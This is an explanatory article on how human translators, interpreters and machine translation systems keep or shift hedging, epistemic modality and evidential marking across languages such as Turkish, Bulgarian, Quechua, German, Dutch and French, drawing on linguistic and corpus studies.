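# How machine translation handles hedging and certainty across languages

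## How languages express certainty and sources of information

Besides describing what happened, a sentence can show how certain the speaker is of it and how the speaker came to know it. English expresses both mostly with optional words, such as "probably", "may" and "reportedly". In Turkish and Bulgarian, the past-tense forms of the verb indicate how the speaker knows.

A translation can describe an event correctly but express more or less certainty about it than the original does. This difference is a certainty shift. For example, translating "the drug may cause liver damage" as "the drug causes liver damage" strengthens the claim.

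### The basic terms

Epistemic modality is the expression of how likely or certain a speaker takes a statement to be, as with "may" in "The drug may cause liver damage". A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps" in "Perhaps the drug causes liver damage". A booster strengthens that commitment, as "clearly" does in "The drug clearly causes liver damage". The categories overlap, since the modal verb "may" is also a hedge.

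An evidential is a grammatical form that shows whether the speaker witnessed something, inferred it or was told it. Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, has five verb endings for "He played soccer". *Epistemicity in language* (Grzech and Bergqvist, 2025) discusses the example *diiga apeti*, in which the ending *-ti* shows that the speaker heard the game but did not see it. A reportative marks a statement as coming from someone else, whether or not the speaker doubts it. Lezgian, spoken in the eastern Caucasus, has a reportative ending *-lda*, which turns "There will be a meeting today" into "They say there will be a meeting today". The term "epistemic marker" covers hedges, boosters, epistemic modals and evidentials.

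By this definition, the English word "reportedly" is not an evidential, because it is an ordinary adverb rather than part of the grammar. In *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, the linguist de Haan applies the same restriction to 418 languages and finds no grammatical evidentials in 181 of them. Another 166 have only indirect evidentials, which cover inference and report, and 71 also have direct ones, for what the speaker saw or otherwise sensed. More than half of the sample therefore has evidentials. Other linguists put the share at about a quarter, counting only languages with a specialised set of evidential forms, while de Haan also counts auxiliary verbs and particles.

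### How sure the speaker is and how the speaker knows

Certainty and source of information can't be treated as one scale, with things seen at the top and things heard from others at the bottom. *From Fables to Newspapers* (Simeonova and Arslan, 2025) includes three Bulgarian sentences about giving birth that show why. Bulgarian has three evidential forms in the past tense, and all three sentences use the same verb.

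| Form | Bulgarian | English | Basis for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *Rodih sina si prez 1956* | I gave birth to my son in 1956 | The speaker's own experience |
| Indirect | *Baba mi e rodila bašta mi prez 1956* | My grandmother gave birth to my father in 1956 | Indirect evidence of any kind |
| Reportative | *Kotkata im rodila* | Their cat gave birth | The neighbours told the speaker |

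The two sentences about 1956 are equally certain, since most people are quite sure what year their father was born. But the granddaughter cannot use the direct form, because she was not yet born, and the mother cannot use the indirect form for a birth she went through herself.

The sentence about the cat suits someone who has just run into the neighbours and is asked what is new with them. The neighbours told the speaker about their own cat, and the speaker has no particular reason to doubt them. Simeonova and Arslan conclude that the reportative does not by convention lower certainty. First-hand experience does not guarantee certainty either, since a dreamer in a sense experiences events first-hand, yet those events are anything but certain.

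The distinction between first-hand and second-hand information is hard to preserve in English. "Their cat allegedly gave birth" marks the information as second-hand, but it also suggests that someone might be lying. "Their cat gave birth" avoids that suggestion but doesn't show that the information is second-hand.

### The dispute over evidentials and modality

Linguists disagree about whether evidentials are a kind of epistemic modality or a separate category. F. R. Palmer took the first view in an influential 1986 book, arguing that a speaker who presents something as deduced, as hearsay or as how things appear is declining to present it as fact. Zygmunt Frajzyngier also tied ways of knowing to degrees of certainty, which gives a ranking from visual evidence, the most believable, down to hearsay.

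De Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, rejects both positions. He argues that speakers use an epistemic modal to evaluate the evidence and assign the statement a degree of confidence, whereas they use an evidential to assert that evidence exists, without evaluating it. He cites grammars of languages in which "reported" does not mean "doubtful". In Kashaya Pomo, from northern California, speakers present every statement that carries an evidential as certain and true. In Iquito, a South American language, the reportative, which marks a statement as reported, casts no doubt on it.

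De Haan's other argument comes from negation. The Dutch sentence *Het moet een goede film zijn* can express a judgement ("It must be a good film") or a report ("It is said to be a good film"). To say that the film need not be good, Dutch uses another verb, as in *Het hoeft geen goede film te zijn*. This sentence negates only the judgement and cannot mean "It is not said to be a good film". De Haan holds that across languages, negation can apply to an epistemic modal but never to a fully grammatical evidential.

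*Evidence type, evidence location, evidence strength* (Matthewson, 2020) defends the opposite view, that all evidentials carry epistemic modal meaning and all epistemic modals carry evidential meaning. Direct evidentials are the obvious obstacle, because "I saw it" seems to strengthen a claim, while most linguists take a modal to weaken one. Matthewson replies that "direct" conflates the type of evidence (seen, heard, reported), its location (the event itself or only its results) and its strength (how far the speaker trusts it). A marker can be direct in one respect and indirect in another. For example, *lákw7a* in St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, requires evidence from the senses but excludes seeing the event. Speakers use it when they hear someone coming but cannot see them. Matthewson argues that directness in any of the three respects is compatible with modal meaning.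 Her "strength" corresponds closely, but not completely, to certainty.

Linguists disagree about what the English verb "must" signals. Someone looking at pouring rain cannot naturally say "It must be raining", but someone who sees people come in with wet umbrellas can. Von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, conclude from such cases that "must" signals an inference. De Haan disagrees because the same evidence, such as a light in the window, can support "John is at home", "John must be at home" or "John may be at home". In his view, speakers choose "must" based on how they weigh the evidence, not on whether they have any.

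Linguists disagree about whether "must" also weakens a claim. In the standard logical treatment, "must p" is true when p holds in every possibility compatible with what is known. Since whatever is known is true, the actual situation is one of those possibilities, so "must p" entails p. Yet "The keys must be in the kitchen drawer" sounds less certain than "The keys are in the kitchen drawer". The semanticist Angelika Kratzer accounted for this intuition by counting only the possibilities in which things take their normal course. If the actual situation is abnormal, p can be false even though "must p" is true. Von Fintel and Gillies keep the strong meaning and add that "must" signals that the speaker reached the conclusion indirectly.

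Some recent work groups both categories under the wider term "epistemicity", which Grzech and Bergqvist use for everything speakers do to claim knowledge, disclaim it or attribute it to others. They doubt that evidentials can be adequately defined by source of information, even in textbook cases like Tuyuca, because people also use these forms in conversation to settle who has the right to know something.

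The dispute affects what counts as a faithful translation. An English word that expresses mild uncertainty may translate a reportative well if the reportative itself weakens the claim somewhat. Otherwise, the word adds a doubt that the original speaker never expressed. Whether reportatives weaken claims may well differ from one language to another.

### Obligatory and optional marking

In some languages, speakers must always specify the source of their information (Aikhenvald, 2015). The Bulgarian past tense, for example, has no form that is neutral about the source, so a speaker who wants to say that a cat gave birth has to choose one of three forms.

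Turkish has two past-tense endings, *-DI* and *-mIş*, where the capitals stand for sounds that change to fit the word. *Nurhayat çok güzel bir şarkı söyledi* means that Nurhayat sang a very beautiful song. In Simeonova and Arslan's analysis, it also means that the speaker witnessed the event or took part in it. Changing *söyledi* to *söylemiş* means that the speaker was told about it or worked it out. Meriçli, in *Indirect Evidence in Denotation & Discourse*, accepts this account of *-mIş* but argues that *-DI* is simply the unmarked past, and that hearers presume direct evidence from it because the speaker could have used *-mIş* and did not.

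Even when a language requires speakers to mark their source of information, they must judge which marker fits. Turkish speakers normally use *-mIş* to report a grandfather's birth but *-DI* in "Atatürk was born in Thessaloniki", about Turkey's first president, although they witnessed neither birth. Meriçli's explanation is that *-mIş* is appropriate when, for every piece of evidence the speaker has, a better piece is realistically available. Family records that the speaker has never examined could be better evidence about a grandfather than what relatives said. Historians have studied the records on Atatürk so thoroughly that no better evidence is left to find. A pupil who has only just learned where Atatürk was born may still use *-mIş*.

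Quechuan languages, spoken in the Andes and neighbouring lowlands, have often served as another example of obligatory marking. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech (2025), in *From source of information to speaker commitments*, correct this. In the Quechua of Cuzco, Peru, a speaker can attach one of three particles to *parashan*, "it is raining":

- *parashan=mi*: the speaker sees the rain;
- *parashan=si*: someone told the speaker;
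- *parashan=chá*: the speaker conjectures it.

The sentence is also grammatical with no particle, and hearers usually understand it much as they would with *=mi*. Speakers can also use *=mi* for things they haven't seen. A Cuzco speaker who has never left Peru can use it to say that there are elephants in Africa, having learned this from a teacher or a textbook. The linguist Martina Faller therefore describes *=mi* as showing that the speaker has the best possible grounds for that kind of fact. In Conchucos Quechua, further north, a speaker used *=mi* when guessing from the rattle of a closed box that it held a marker pen. Bendezú-Araujo and Grzech analyse *=mi* there as strengthening the speaker's public commitment to the statement.

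English "apparently" is optional too, and vaguer than any of these particles. According to *Apparently in an English-Swedish Cross-linguistic Perspective* (Aijmer, 2024), it covers both inference ("Apparently John has been playing football", said on seeing his dirty clothes) and hearsay, and expresses weaker certainty than "clearly" or "obviously". Leaving it out indicates very little about the speaker's source, since "The minister resigned" is correct English whether the speaker was in the room, read about it or noticed the empty office.

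### What translators drop and what they have to supply

The linguist Jakobson wrote in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* that languages differ essentially "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". English can convey everything that *-mIş* conveys by adding phrases such as "I am told that" or "it turns out that", just as it can translate a special grammatical form for pairs with the words "two brothers". But English grammar doesn't require these phrases. A translation reads well without them, and adding "I am told" to every verb in a long story would make it hard to read. The most natural English version therefore often omits the information.

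Translation is harder when the target language requires information that the source language can leave out. Jakobson's example is the English sentence "I hired a worker", which doesn't specify whether the hiring was completed or whether the worker was a man or a woman. A Russian translator has to know both, because the form of the verb depends on the first and the choice of noun depends on the second.

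Evidentials create the same difficulty. To translate "Their cat gave birth" into Bulgarian, a translator has to choose a verb form that shows whether the speaker saw the birth, has indirect evidence of it or heard about it from someone else. Sometimes general knowledge settles the choice. For example, a speaker cannot have seen their grandmother give birth to their father. The surrounding text can also settle it, as can the type of text, since newspapers, for instance, have their own conventions for using these forms. Where none of this helps, the translator has to guess, and the Bulgarian reader cannot tell whether the form reflects a guess or what the original speaker meant.

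Losses and guesses can also accumulate when a text is translated back and forth. Jakobson recalls that the Geneva linguist Serge Karcevski compared this process to a series of unfavourable currency exchanges. For example, a Turkish sentence that reports hearsay with *-mIş* can become a plain English past and return to Turkish with *-DI*, which a Turkish reader may take for eyewitness testimony. Jakobson adds that less is lost when the context is richer.

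### One Turkish sentence in English

In Meriçli's Turkish example *Hakan eve erken gelmiş* ("Hakan came home early"), the verb "come" takes the suffix *-mIş*. A speaker could say this after inferring Hakan's return from his briefcase in the living room, without seeing him, or after hearing about it from his sister. *Geldi*, with *-DI*, would be wrong in both situations.

The translation "Hakan came home early" keeps the person, the event and the time, but loses the sign that the speaker did not see him arrive. It rightly adds no doubt, because *-mIş* need not express any. A speaker who trusts the sister may fully believe her. English readers will not necessarily assume that the speaker saw Hakan arrive, but nothing in the sentence indicates otherwise.

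"Hakan apparently came home early" keeps the indirectness of the Turkish and, like it, leaves open whether the speaker inferred this from seeing a briefcase or heard it from a sister. But it may sound more reserved than the Turkish. Meriçli uses "apparently" in some translations to bring out the contrast with *-DI*, but warns that it is not always satisfactory.

"Hakan must have come home early" works when the speaker is inferring from the briefcase. It makes the inference more explicit than the Turkish does, and on many accounts it also makes the claim sound less than certain. It is wrong when the speaker heard the news from the sister, because it replaces a report with reasoning the speaker never did. Von Fintel and Gillies point out that nobody who has read the newspaper report of a basketball game says "The Knicks must have lost again", and they suggest "apparently" for such cases.

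Specialists also translate *-mIş* in different ways. The World Atlas of Language Structures has two translations of a similar sentence, *Ahmet gelmiş*. De Haan translates it as "Ahmet must have come" in *Turkish / Coding of Evidentiality* and as "Ahmet came" in *Turkish / Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, with a note that the speaker did not witness it. Kappler and Tsiplakou (2018) quote examples from a Turkish grammar that translate *-mIş* as "apparently" and "it seems that". One of the examples has "supposedly", where the speaker is keeping a distance from the claim, but the Turkish sentence also contains a separate word for "supposedly".

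Some uses of *-mIş* don't fit any of these versions. A woman who opens the door and finds Hakan there can exclaim *Erken gelmişsin!*, "You're here early!" She can see him, and the ending expresses her surprise.

### How translation systems choose words

A neural machine translation system, the kind Google Translate and DeepL have used since the late 2010s, is a network trained on a very large number of sentences paired with their translations. The software splits the original into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the Turkish *gelmiş* may stay whole or become *gel* and *miş*. The network converts these tokens into lists of numbers that represent each one in its context, then builds the translation one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the original *x* and the translation so far. The probability of a whole translation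 *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*), and so on. Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probabilities to the translations in its examples.

Suppose that after "Hakan" a system gives "came" a probability of 0.75, "apparently" 0.15 and "must" 0.10 (the numbers are invented). A program that always takes the most likely token will write "came" every time and continue from "Hakan came", even though versions with a marker had a quarter of the probability. Many systems use beam search, which keeps several unfinished translations and compares their total probabilities. A program can also draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, in which case "apparently" would sometimes appear.

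A large language model, or LLM, also works token by token but is trained differently. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text, only a small part of which consists of translations. Its developers then usually train it further on instructions and on human preferences between answers. To get a translation, the user supplies an instruction and the text, which the model continues. The probability of each new token depends on all the text before it, which can include the rest of the document or a request to mark hearsay. Some models write out intermediate reasoning first, which also influences the translation. To translate "came" from English into Turkish, either kind of system has to produce *geldi* or *gelmiş* without being able to check whether the speaker saw Hakan come in. An earlier mention of his sister or his briefcase can raise the probability of *gelmiş*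 if the system receives that part of the text along with the sentence.

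## How human translators and interpreters change certainty

Machine translation systems learn largely from human translations, which are also the natural standard for judging them. Professional translators drop endings that mark a statement as hearsay and occasionally turn a guess into a fact, so a machine that does the same isn't necessarily doing worse than a person.

Researchers study these changes in two ways. Some compare a text with its translation sentence by sentence, which shows what the translator changed. Others compare translations with texts written directly in the target language. This shows whether translations read like other texts in their genre, but any difference may come from the source texts rather than the translators.

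### Court judgments in Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the only common-law jurisdiction whose courts work in both Chinese and English. The courts publish English translations of some Chinese judgments by court translators, but these translations have no legal status. Su, Liu and Cheung (2023), in *Epistemic modality in translated and non-translated English court judgments of Hong Kong*, compared 200 of these translations (about 568,000 words) with 200 judgments that judges wrote in English (about 756,000 words). All 400 came from the High Court between 2000 and 2020.

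The researchers listed 112 possible epistemic markers, such as "may", "in my view" and "it seems that". They removed uses unrelated to certainty, such as "must" in "the prosecution must prove", which expresses an obligation. They then sorted the markers into three levels, roughly "possibly", "probably" and "certainly". The table gives frequencies per million words.

| Marker | Written in English | Translated from Chinese |
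|---|---|---|
| All epistemic markers | 4,853 | 3,862 |
| Low certainty | 1,338 | 1,222 |
| Medium certainty | 2,486 | 1,671 |
| High certainty | 1,029 | 968 |
| "might" | 324 | 428 |
| "must" | 199 | 135 |
| "it seems that" | 194 | 25 |
| "obviously" | 89 | 188 |

The translated judgments have about 20% fewer markers. About four fifths of the shortfall is in the middle of the scale, in expressions such as "it seems that", "likely to" and "I think". The translated judgments also have more "might" and less "must", which would suggest more caution, but "obviously", "absolutely" and "definitely" are each at least twice as common.

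Su and colleagues also report that high-certainty markers are significantly rarer in the translations, but their counts, 778 in the English originals and 550 in the translations, don't support this. The log-likelihood test they use gives about 1.2 for these counts, below the 3.84 they require for significance. They also class "apparently" as a high-certainty marker, although Aijmer describes it as weaker than "clearly" or "obviously". Without "apparently", the two rates are almost equal, at 917 and 927 per million.

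Several things could explain the missing middle. Hong Kong judges who write in Chinese favour a terse, formal style with classical expressions, and they seldom use nouns such as "possibility" to show how certain they are. "Possibility" occurs 74 times per million words in the English originals and never in the translations. The translators all work in one court office, and its training in set norms may narrow their vocabulary. The two sets of judgments may also contain different mixes of cases. The courts select judgments of jurisprudential value for translation, so more of the translated ones may come from the Court of Appeal, where three judges usually sit together. This would help to explain why "in our view" occurs 222 times per million words in the translations and never in the English originals. The phrase may also reflect a formula meaning "this court considers", which Chinese judgments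 regularly use.

Su and colleagues largely left the Chinese originals out of their analysis, so they cannot determine how much each cause contributes. A translator who copied every marker from a Chinese judgment with few hedges would produce the same shortfall without changing the certainty of any claim. They do give one example of a real change in certainty, in which a judge wrote that a defendant's evidence appeared inherently incredible and the translator left out the word for "appeared".

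### Turkish evidentials in Orhan Pamuk's novels

Two studies compare the Turkish novelist Orhan Pamuk's writing directly with its translations. They examine how translators render the evidential ending *-mIş* in English and Russian, neither of which has grammatical evidentials.

In *Türkçe Dil Bilgisel Kanıtsalların Kurgusal Anlatıda Kullanımı ve İngilizceye Çevirisi*, Üzüm, Demir and Polat (2023) compared the Turkish text of *My Name Is Red* with Erdağ Göknar's English translation. They built searchable versions of the Turkish (122,134 words) and the English (185,826 words), and discussed some twenty passages, but did not count how often the translator keeps or loses the evidential. Göknar sometimes states the source of information explicitly. When a character has heard that Enishte Effendi has a nephew, the Turkish shows this only through the ending on *varmış* ("there is, I hear"), while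 the English begins "I was told that". In another passage, he uses "apparently" for someone else's opinion about how a miniaturist should work.

Elsewhere he leaves the ending untranslated, and how much this matters depends on the surrounding text. One character, asked how they know that their father is dead, answers that their mother said so and adds *dönmeyecekmiş*, which is translated as "He won't be returning." Readers still know where the information comes from, because the previous sentence mentions the mother. But according to Üzüm and colleagues, *dönmeyecek*, without the evidential, would suggest that the character believes the news, while *dönmeyecekmiş* leaves responsibility for it with the mother. The English doesn't show which form the character chose.

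Traditional stories lose less in translation. Turkish storytellers use *-mIş* to set a tale apart from the real world, and Göknar gets the same effect by opening with "Once upon a time". After that, a plain past tense is enough, since no reader will think the narrator witnessed the events.

A harder case is a letter whose writer concludes from experience that people do not fall in love by looking at a picture. The Turkish verb has the evidential ending, while the English translation describes the idea that they do as "a mistake to believe". Üzüm and colleagues hold that the Turkish leaves some room for doubt and that the translation turns it into a definite judgement. They are right if an inferential ending weakens a claim. But if evidentials do not evaluate the evidence, as de Haan holds, the translation has lost only the sign that the writer is making an inference.

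To prevent such losses, Üzüm and colleagues suggest using English adverbs, including "reportedly", "allegedly" and "supposedly" for hearsay. Using "allegedly" or "supposedly" for every piece of hearsay would add doubts that Pamuk's characters never expressed.

The Russian study does provide counts. Kozera-Sławomirska (2026), in *Эвиденциальность в турецко-русском сопоставительном освещении (на материале перевода)*, took 100 passages with *-mIş* from *The Museum of Innocence*, 42 from dialogue and 58 from narration, and sorted them by what the Russian translator, A. Avrutina, had done:

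- in about 46%, she used an ordinary verb form with no sign of the source;
- in about 24%, she added a word such as *navernoe* ("probably") or *okazyvaetsya* ("it turns out");
- in about 20%, she presented the content as the speaker's own feeling, thought or memory;
- in about 9%, she changed the point of view or rebuilt the sentence.

She added words mostly in dialogue, where the speaker's attitude matters to the scene, and used the plain verb more often in narration.

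Some of her choices raise the certainty and others lower it. In one scene, a woman says of a young man *Alay etti sanmıştır*, roughly "He must have thought they were making fun of him." In the Russian, the woman says he decided they were laughing at him, which presents a guess about his thoughts as knowledge. In another scene, a speaker uses *kalmış* to say something has been left in the pocket of his other jacket, and the Russian adds *navernoe* ("probably"). The Turkish ending shows that he is inferring this, but not necessarily that he is unsure.

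However, the 46% is not a rate of lost evidentials, because many of the 100 passages contain the compound ending *-mIştI*, which often works like the English past perfect. When the narrator of *The Museum of Innocence* says *Çok içmiştim*, "I had drunk a lot", he is reporting his own drinking, so a plain Russian past tense loses little or no information about how he knows. Üzüm and colleagues left this ending out of their analysis for that reason. Kozera-Sławomirska treats it as combining the past perfect with evidential meaning, and all 14 examples she prints for feelings, thoughts and memories contain it. A count limited to inference and hearsay could give quite different percentages.

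### Bilinguals translating single sentences

A translator of a novel can rely on context and has a style to maintain. In *Lost in translation, apparently*, Tosun and Filipović (2022) removed both influences by giving Turkish-English bilinguals standalone sentences about past events, some known first-hand and some not. The participants translated the sentences and made confidence judgements.

According to Üzüm and colleagues' summary of the results, participants translating into English usually left out the Turkish marking of indirect information without replacing it. Those who had learned English early in life marked indirect information less often than those who had learned it later. Early learners may feel no need to add "apparently" because they grew up with plain past tenses, which are normal in English. A later study, *Better late than early* (Tosun and Filipović, 2024), examined the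 effect of formal training in the second language. Late learners have often studied English in a classroom, where teachers and textbooks draw attention to differences like this between Turkish and English.

In research published in 2009 and cited by Üzüm and colleagues, Éva Csató found that translations from Swedish and English into Turkish preserved evidential meaning better than translations out of Turkish. Filipović also cites Csató's work on Turkish and Swedish as evidence that an original and its translation can differ considerably in evidential information. Tosun and Filipović attribute the difference between the two directions to the Turkish ending *-mIş*, which a translator working into Turkish can use for both "reportedly" and "evidently". A translator working out of Turkish must work out which the speaker meant, or leave the matter open by writing neither.

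Isolated sentences make that choice especially hard. Given only *Hakan eve erken gelmiş*, with no mention of the briefcase or the sister, a translator has no basis for choosing between "must have come" and "I hear he came". Leaving out the evidential meaning is then a reasonable way to avoid a wrong guess. People therefore probably lose less evidential information in connected text than they did in the experiment. A machine translation system that receives one sentence at a time is in a similar position to the translators in the experiment.

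### Two standards of a good translation

Whether these changes are mistakes depends on what a translation is supposed to do. By one standard, the translator should keep the strength of every claim, so that readers of the translation are as sure or unsure as readers of the original. By another, the translator should meet target readers' expectations of the genre, even if that means removing some markers and adding others. Üzüm and colleagues describe the same tension in Pamuk's case, where leaving out the evidential loses meaning but readers also expect a translation to follow the habits of English storytelling.

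Researchers can tell whether a translator kept the strength of a claim only by comparing the translation with its source. Su and colleagues call the fit with target readers' expectations "textual fit", a term the translation scholar Łucja Biel defines as the linguistic distance between translations and comparable texts that are not translations. The English versions of Hong Kong's Chinese judgments fit imperfectly with judgments written in English, but they may still match their Chinese sources closely.

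*These forecasts may be substantially different from actual results* (Kranich and Bicsár, 2012) examines the letters to shareholders that open companies' annual reports, including letters written in English, written in German, and translated from English into German. It distinguishes two reasons for using words like "perhaps". Writers may be unsure, or they may be softening praise of their own company to avoid seeming boastful. Kranich and Bicsár expected the softening use to vary most between cultures.

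Suppose an American chief executive writes, "We can perhaps be a little proud of this result." A translator who keeps every hedge will write *Auf dieses Ergebnis können wir vielleicht ein wenig stolz sein*. If German shareholders expect plainer language from a chief executive, the modesty may strike them as odd or even as a sign of trouble. A translator who takes this into account will drop the hedges and write *Auf dieses Ergebnis können wir stolz sein*, "We can be proud of this result." This sentence is stronger than the original, but it gives German readers the right idea of what the executive thinks, because the hedges expressed modesty rather than doubt.

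Suppose the same letter also includes the sentence "Perhaps sales will fall next year." *Der Umsatz wird im nächsten Jahr vielleicht sinken* keeps the uncertainty. Without *vielleicht*, a fall in sales that the company only considered possible becomes a prediction, and shareholders might sell because of it. Deleting the same word was good practice in the earlier sentence but is a serious error here. An automatic check that counts missing hedges would flag both deletions, while an editor who reads only the German might well accept both.

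The target language can also force a choice. German has no single equivalent of "may", so a translator who wants a modal verb has to choose between *könnte* ("could") and *dürfte*, which is closer to "is likely to". Kranich's *Contrastive Pragmatics and Translation* (2016), which covers business writing and popular science, argues that translators adapt more readily to differences like this one between language systems than to differences in communicative habits. On that account, the American executive's modesty is quite likely to survive in German because nothing in German grammar rules it out.

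German readers' expectations have changed, partly because of translations. Becher, House and Kranich compared English popular science texts with their German translations and with German originals, using texts from 1978–1982 and 1999–2002. They attribute some of the changes in German popular science, including changes in how writers hedge, to the influence of English through translation. A translator who follows German conventions today is therefore following a style that earlier translators helped to create. Research on one genre at one time can still distinguish what translators changed from how well the result fits German conventions, if it compares the translations with both the English articles and German originals. Kranich did this for "might", "could", "perhaps" and similar markers in *To hedge or not to hedge*.

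### Do people strengthen claims or weaken them?

Certainty does not shift in one consistent direction across these studies. In the Hong Kong judgments, the rates of strong and weak markers barely change in translation, but medium-strength markers become less frequent. Pamuk's Russian translator adds "probably" in some places and removes "must have" in others. Bilinguals translating isolated Turkish sentences into English typically omit the sign of indirect knowledge, leaving a plain statement. Kozera-Sławomirska argues that readers take such statements as established fact. That would make them stronger in effect than the originals, even where the Turkish speaker was fully convinced, because readers no longer know that the speaker was relying on someone else.

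Findings vary by genre even within one language pair. Like earlier studies of other kinds of English and German text, Kranich and Bicsár found notable differences between shareholder letters in the two languages, but they reached a different conclusion about the translations. Su and colleagues contrast their results with Koźbiał's 2020 study of European Union judgments in English and Polish and judgments of Poland's Supreme Court. Most of the epistemic markers in those judgments expressed high certainty, which is the least common level in Hong Kong. Su and colleagues link this to the difference between civil-law and common-law judging. A phrase like "it is probable that" may therefore stand out more in some courts than in others.

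The medium can affect how translators convey certainty. In Italian versions of six English films, translators handled epistemic markers differently in the dubbed and subtitled dialogue, although both started from the same English lines. Dubbing has to match the actors' lips. Subtitles have to be short enough to read in a few seconds, so a subtitler may cut a word like "perhaps" first, even if it is easy to speak.

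Interpreters at Chinese government press conferences work under even tighter limits because they have to put an official's answer into English on the spot. They also shift modality, which can matter politically. If "may" becomes "will", foreign journalists could report a commitment that the official never made. Some researchers compare the interpreters' English with that of American officials at similar briefings. As with the Hong Kong judgments, this comparison cannot separate the interpreters' choices from the speakers' habits, because a Chinese spokesperson may hedge more or less than an American one. To judge whether a machine handles certainty worse than people do, researchers would need human translations of the same texts, in the same direction and for the same readers.

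## Machine translation of modal verbs and reportative verb forms

When a machine translation system translates "may" or German *soll*, it has to choose wording that shows whether the verb expresses likelihood, permission or duty, how strong the claim is, and whether the writer is making the claim or reporting it. A wrong choice can turn a forecast into permission or a rumour into a reproach, even if the sentence reads well.

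### Likelihood, duty and permission

"The patient may leave hospital on Friday" can mean that the doctors allow it or that it might happen. The usual German translations each express only one of these meanings. *Der Patient darf das Krankenhaus am Freitag verlassen* gives permission, whereas *Der Patient verlässt das Krankenhaus möglicherweise am Freitag* describes a possibility. If the system writes *darf* when the doctor meant only that the patient might leave, the family might come to collect a patient who has not been discharged.

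"Must" causes less trouble, because German *müssen* and French *devoir* have the same two meanings. "The minister must be in Berlin" can express a duty to be there or a conclusion that the minister is there. *Der Minister muss in Berlin sein* is ambiguous in the same way, so a system can translate the sentence correctly whichever meaning the writer intended. The German and English verbs differ when they are negated. *Der Patient muss nicht fasten* means that the patient need not fast, but the word-for-word translation, "The patient must not fast", forbids it.

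The grammar of a sentence often indicates whether "must" expresses a duty or a conclusion. "The minister must resign" is nearly always about duty, and "The minister must have resigned" is normally a conclusion. But "must have" can also state a requirement, as in "Applicants must have completed a degree."

### The strength of a claim

German *könnte* usually expresses possibility, so *Die Regierung könnte stürzen* means "The government could fall". Translating it as "will fall" would make the claim much stronger, and "is likely to fall" somewhat stronger.

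"Might" is also a good translation here, but "could" is safer because it covers another meaning of *könnte*. *Sie könnte das Klavier allein tragen* can mean that she would be able to carry the piano by herself if she wanted to. The translation "She might carry the piano by herself" loses that meaning.

The opposite error occurs with *konnte*, which is *könnte* without its umlaut and is a past tense meaning "was able to". *Die Polizei konnte den Täter festnehmen* means that the police managed to arrest the culprit. If it is translated as "The police could arrest the culprit", which a dictionary might seem to support, most English readers will think the arrest has not happened yet.

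### Reported claims in German, Dutch and French

German, Dutch and French newspapers each use a verb form to report what other people say, but in all three languages the form more often has another meaning. Mortelmans (2024), in *Frequency differences in reportative exceptionality and how to account for them*, classified 200 newspaper examples from each language. The French examples, from *Le Monde*, contain conditional forms of "be" and "have" (*serait*, *aurait*). The Dutch examples, from *De Standaard*, contain *zou*, the past tense of a verb meaning "will". The German examples, from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, contain *soll*, a form of *sollen*, which is related to English "shall". The last two rows of the table combine her counts of meanings with her counts of verb forms.

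| Use | French conditional | Dutch *zou* | German *soll* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical ("would, if …") | 115 | 123 | 0 |
| Future seen from the past ("said she would") | 37 | 40 | 0 |
| Duty, plan or intention | 0 | 0 | 163 |
| Report | 43 | 37 | 37 |
| Inference | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports among present forms | 10 of 97 | 19 of 177 | 11 of 173 |
| Reports among past forms | 33 of 103 | 18 of 23 | 26 of 27 |

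The Dutch uses add up to 201, so one of those counts is slightly off. "Would" suits most of the hypothetical and future uses, which make up about three quarters of the French examples and four fifths of the Dutch ones. A system that translates *serait* and *zou* as "would" will therefore be right most of the time, but it will mistranslate nearly every reportative use.

In German, the form of the second verb is a strong clue to whether *sollen* marks a report. *Der Minister soll zurücktreten* means that the minister is to resign or should resign. *Der Minister soll zurückgetreten sein*, with a past infinitive, means that he is said to have resigned. In the sample, 26 of the 27 examples with a past infinitive were reports. A system that misses this clue may produce "The minister should have resigned", which implies that he didn't.

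With a present infinitive, the system has to rely on the meaning of the sentence. In one German example, Atlético Madrid *soll* be strongly interested in a Spanish international, which is a transfer rumour. In another, aid for people cut off in Australia *soll* arrive on Thursday, which is a plan. The French past form is a much weaker clue than the German one, because *aurait été* can also describe what would have happened in other circumstances. The samples are small and come from one newspaper per language, but the gap between 26 of 27 and 33 of 103 is too wide to be due to chance.

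The three forms also differ in how often writers use them to distance themselves from a claim. According to Mortelmans, this use is most common with the French conditional, less common with *zou*, and rare with *soll*. In one of her French examples, the speaker rejects a claim by calling it out of the question to let people say *que notre société serait fondée sur une logique de domination*, "that our society is founded on a logic of domination". "Reportedly founded" would be absurd in English, but plain "is" works because the beginning of the sentence has already made the rejection clear.

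A reportative form can also pass on a claim without implying doubt. When Queen Elizabeth II tested positive for Covid-19, a Dutch-language news site used *zou* to report Buckingham Palace's description of her symptoms as mild. Translating *zou* as "allegedly" would wrongly add doubt. A German article about the same announcement used the present subjunctive, the German form for indirect speech, instead of *soll*. A system translating *zou* into German therefore has to use either *soll* or the present subjunctive, depending partly on whether the text names who made the claim.

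Dutch and German match well in other cases. Mortelmans found the Dutch sentence *De huidige molen zou gebouwd zijn omstreeks 1640* paired with a German version that uses *soll*. Both mean that the current mill is said to date from around 1640. Translating through English can lose the sense of "is said to" if the English version says only that the mill "was built around 1640".

### "Le président serait malade"

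Writers sometimes use the French conditional out of caution, especially for news that is not yet confirmed, according to the French writing guide of Canada's federal Translation Bureau. One of its examples is *La catastrophe aurait fait trente mille morts*, "The disaster has reportedly killed thirty thousand people". In a newspaper, *Le président serait malade* therefore normally means that someone says the president is ill and the paper does not vouch for it.

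Translated word for word, "Le président serait malade" becomes "The president would be ill". An English reader will expect a condition, such as "if he drank that water", and will conclude that the president is not ill now, or at least that nobody is saying he is. But the French sentence is about his current health. *Les énoncés au conditionnel 'journalistique'*, a study of this use of the conditional, holds that "would" plus a verb can never translate it. English "would" refers to the circumstances in which a statement comes true, while the French journalist uses the conditional to avoid confirming the statement or taking responsibility for it.

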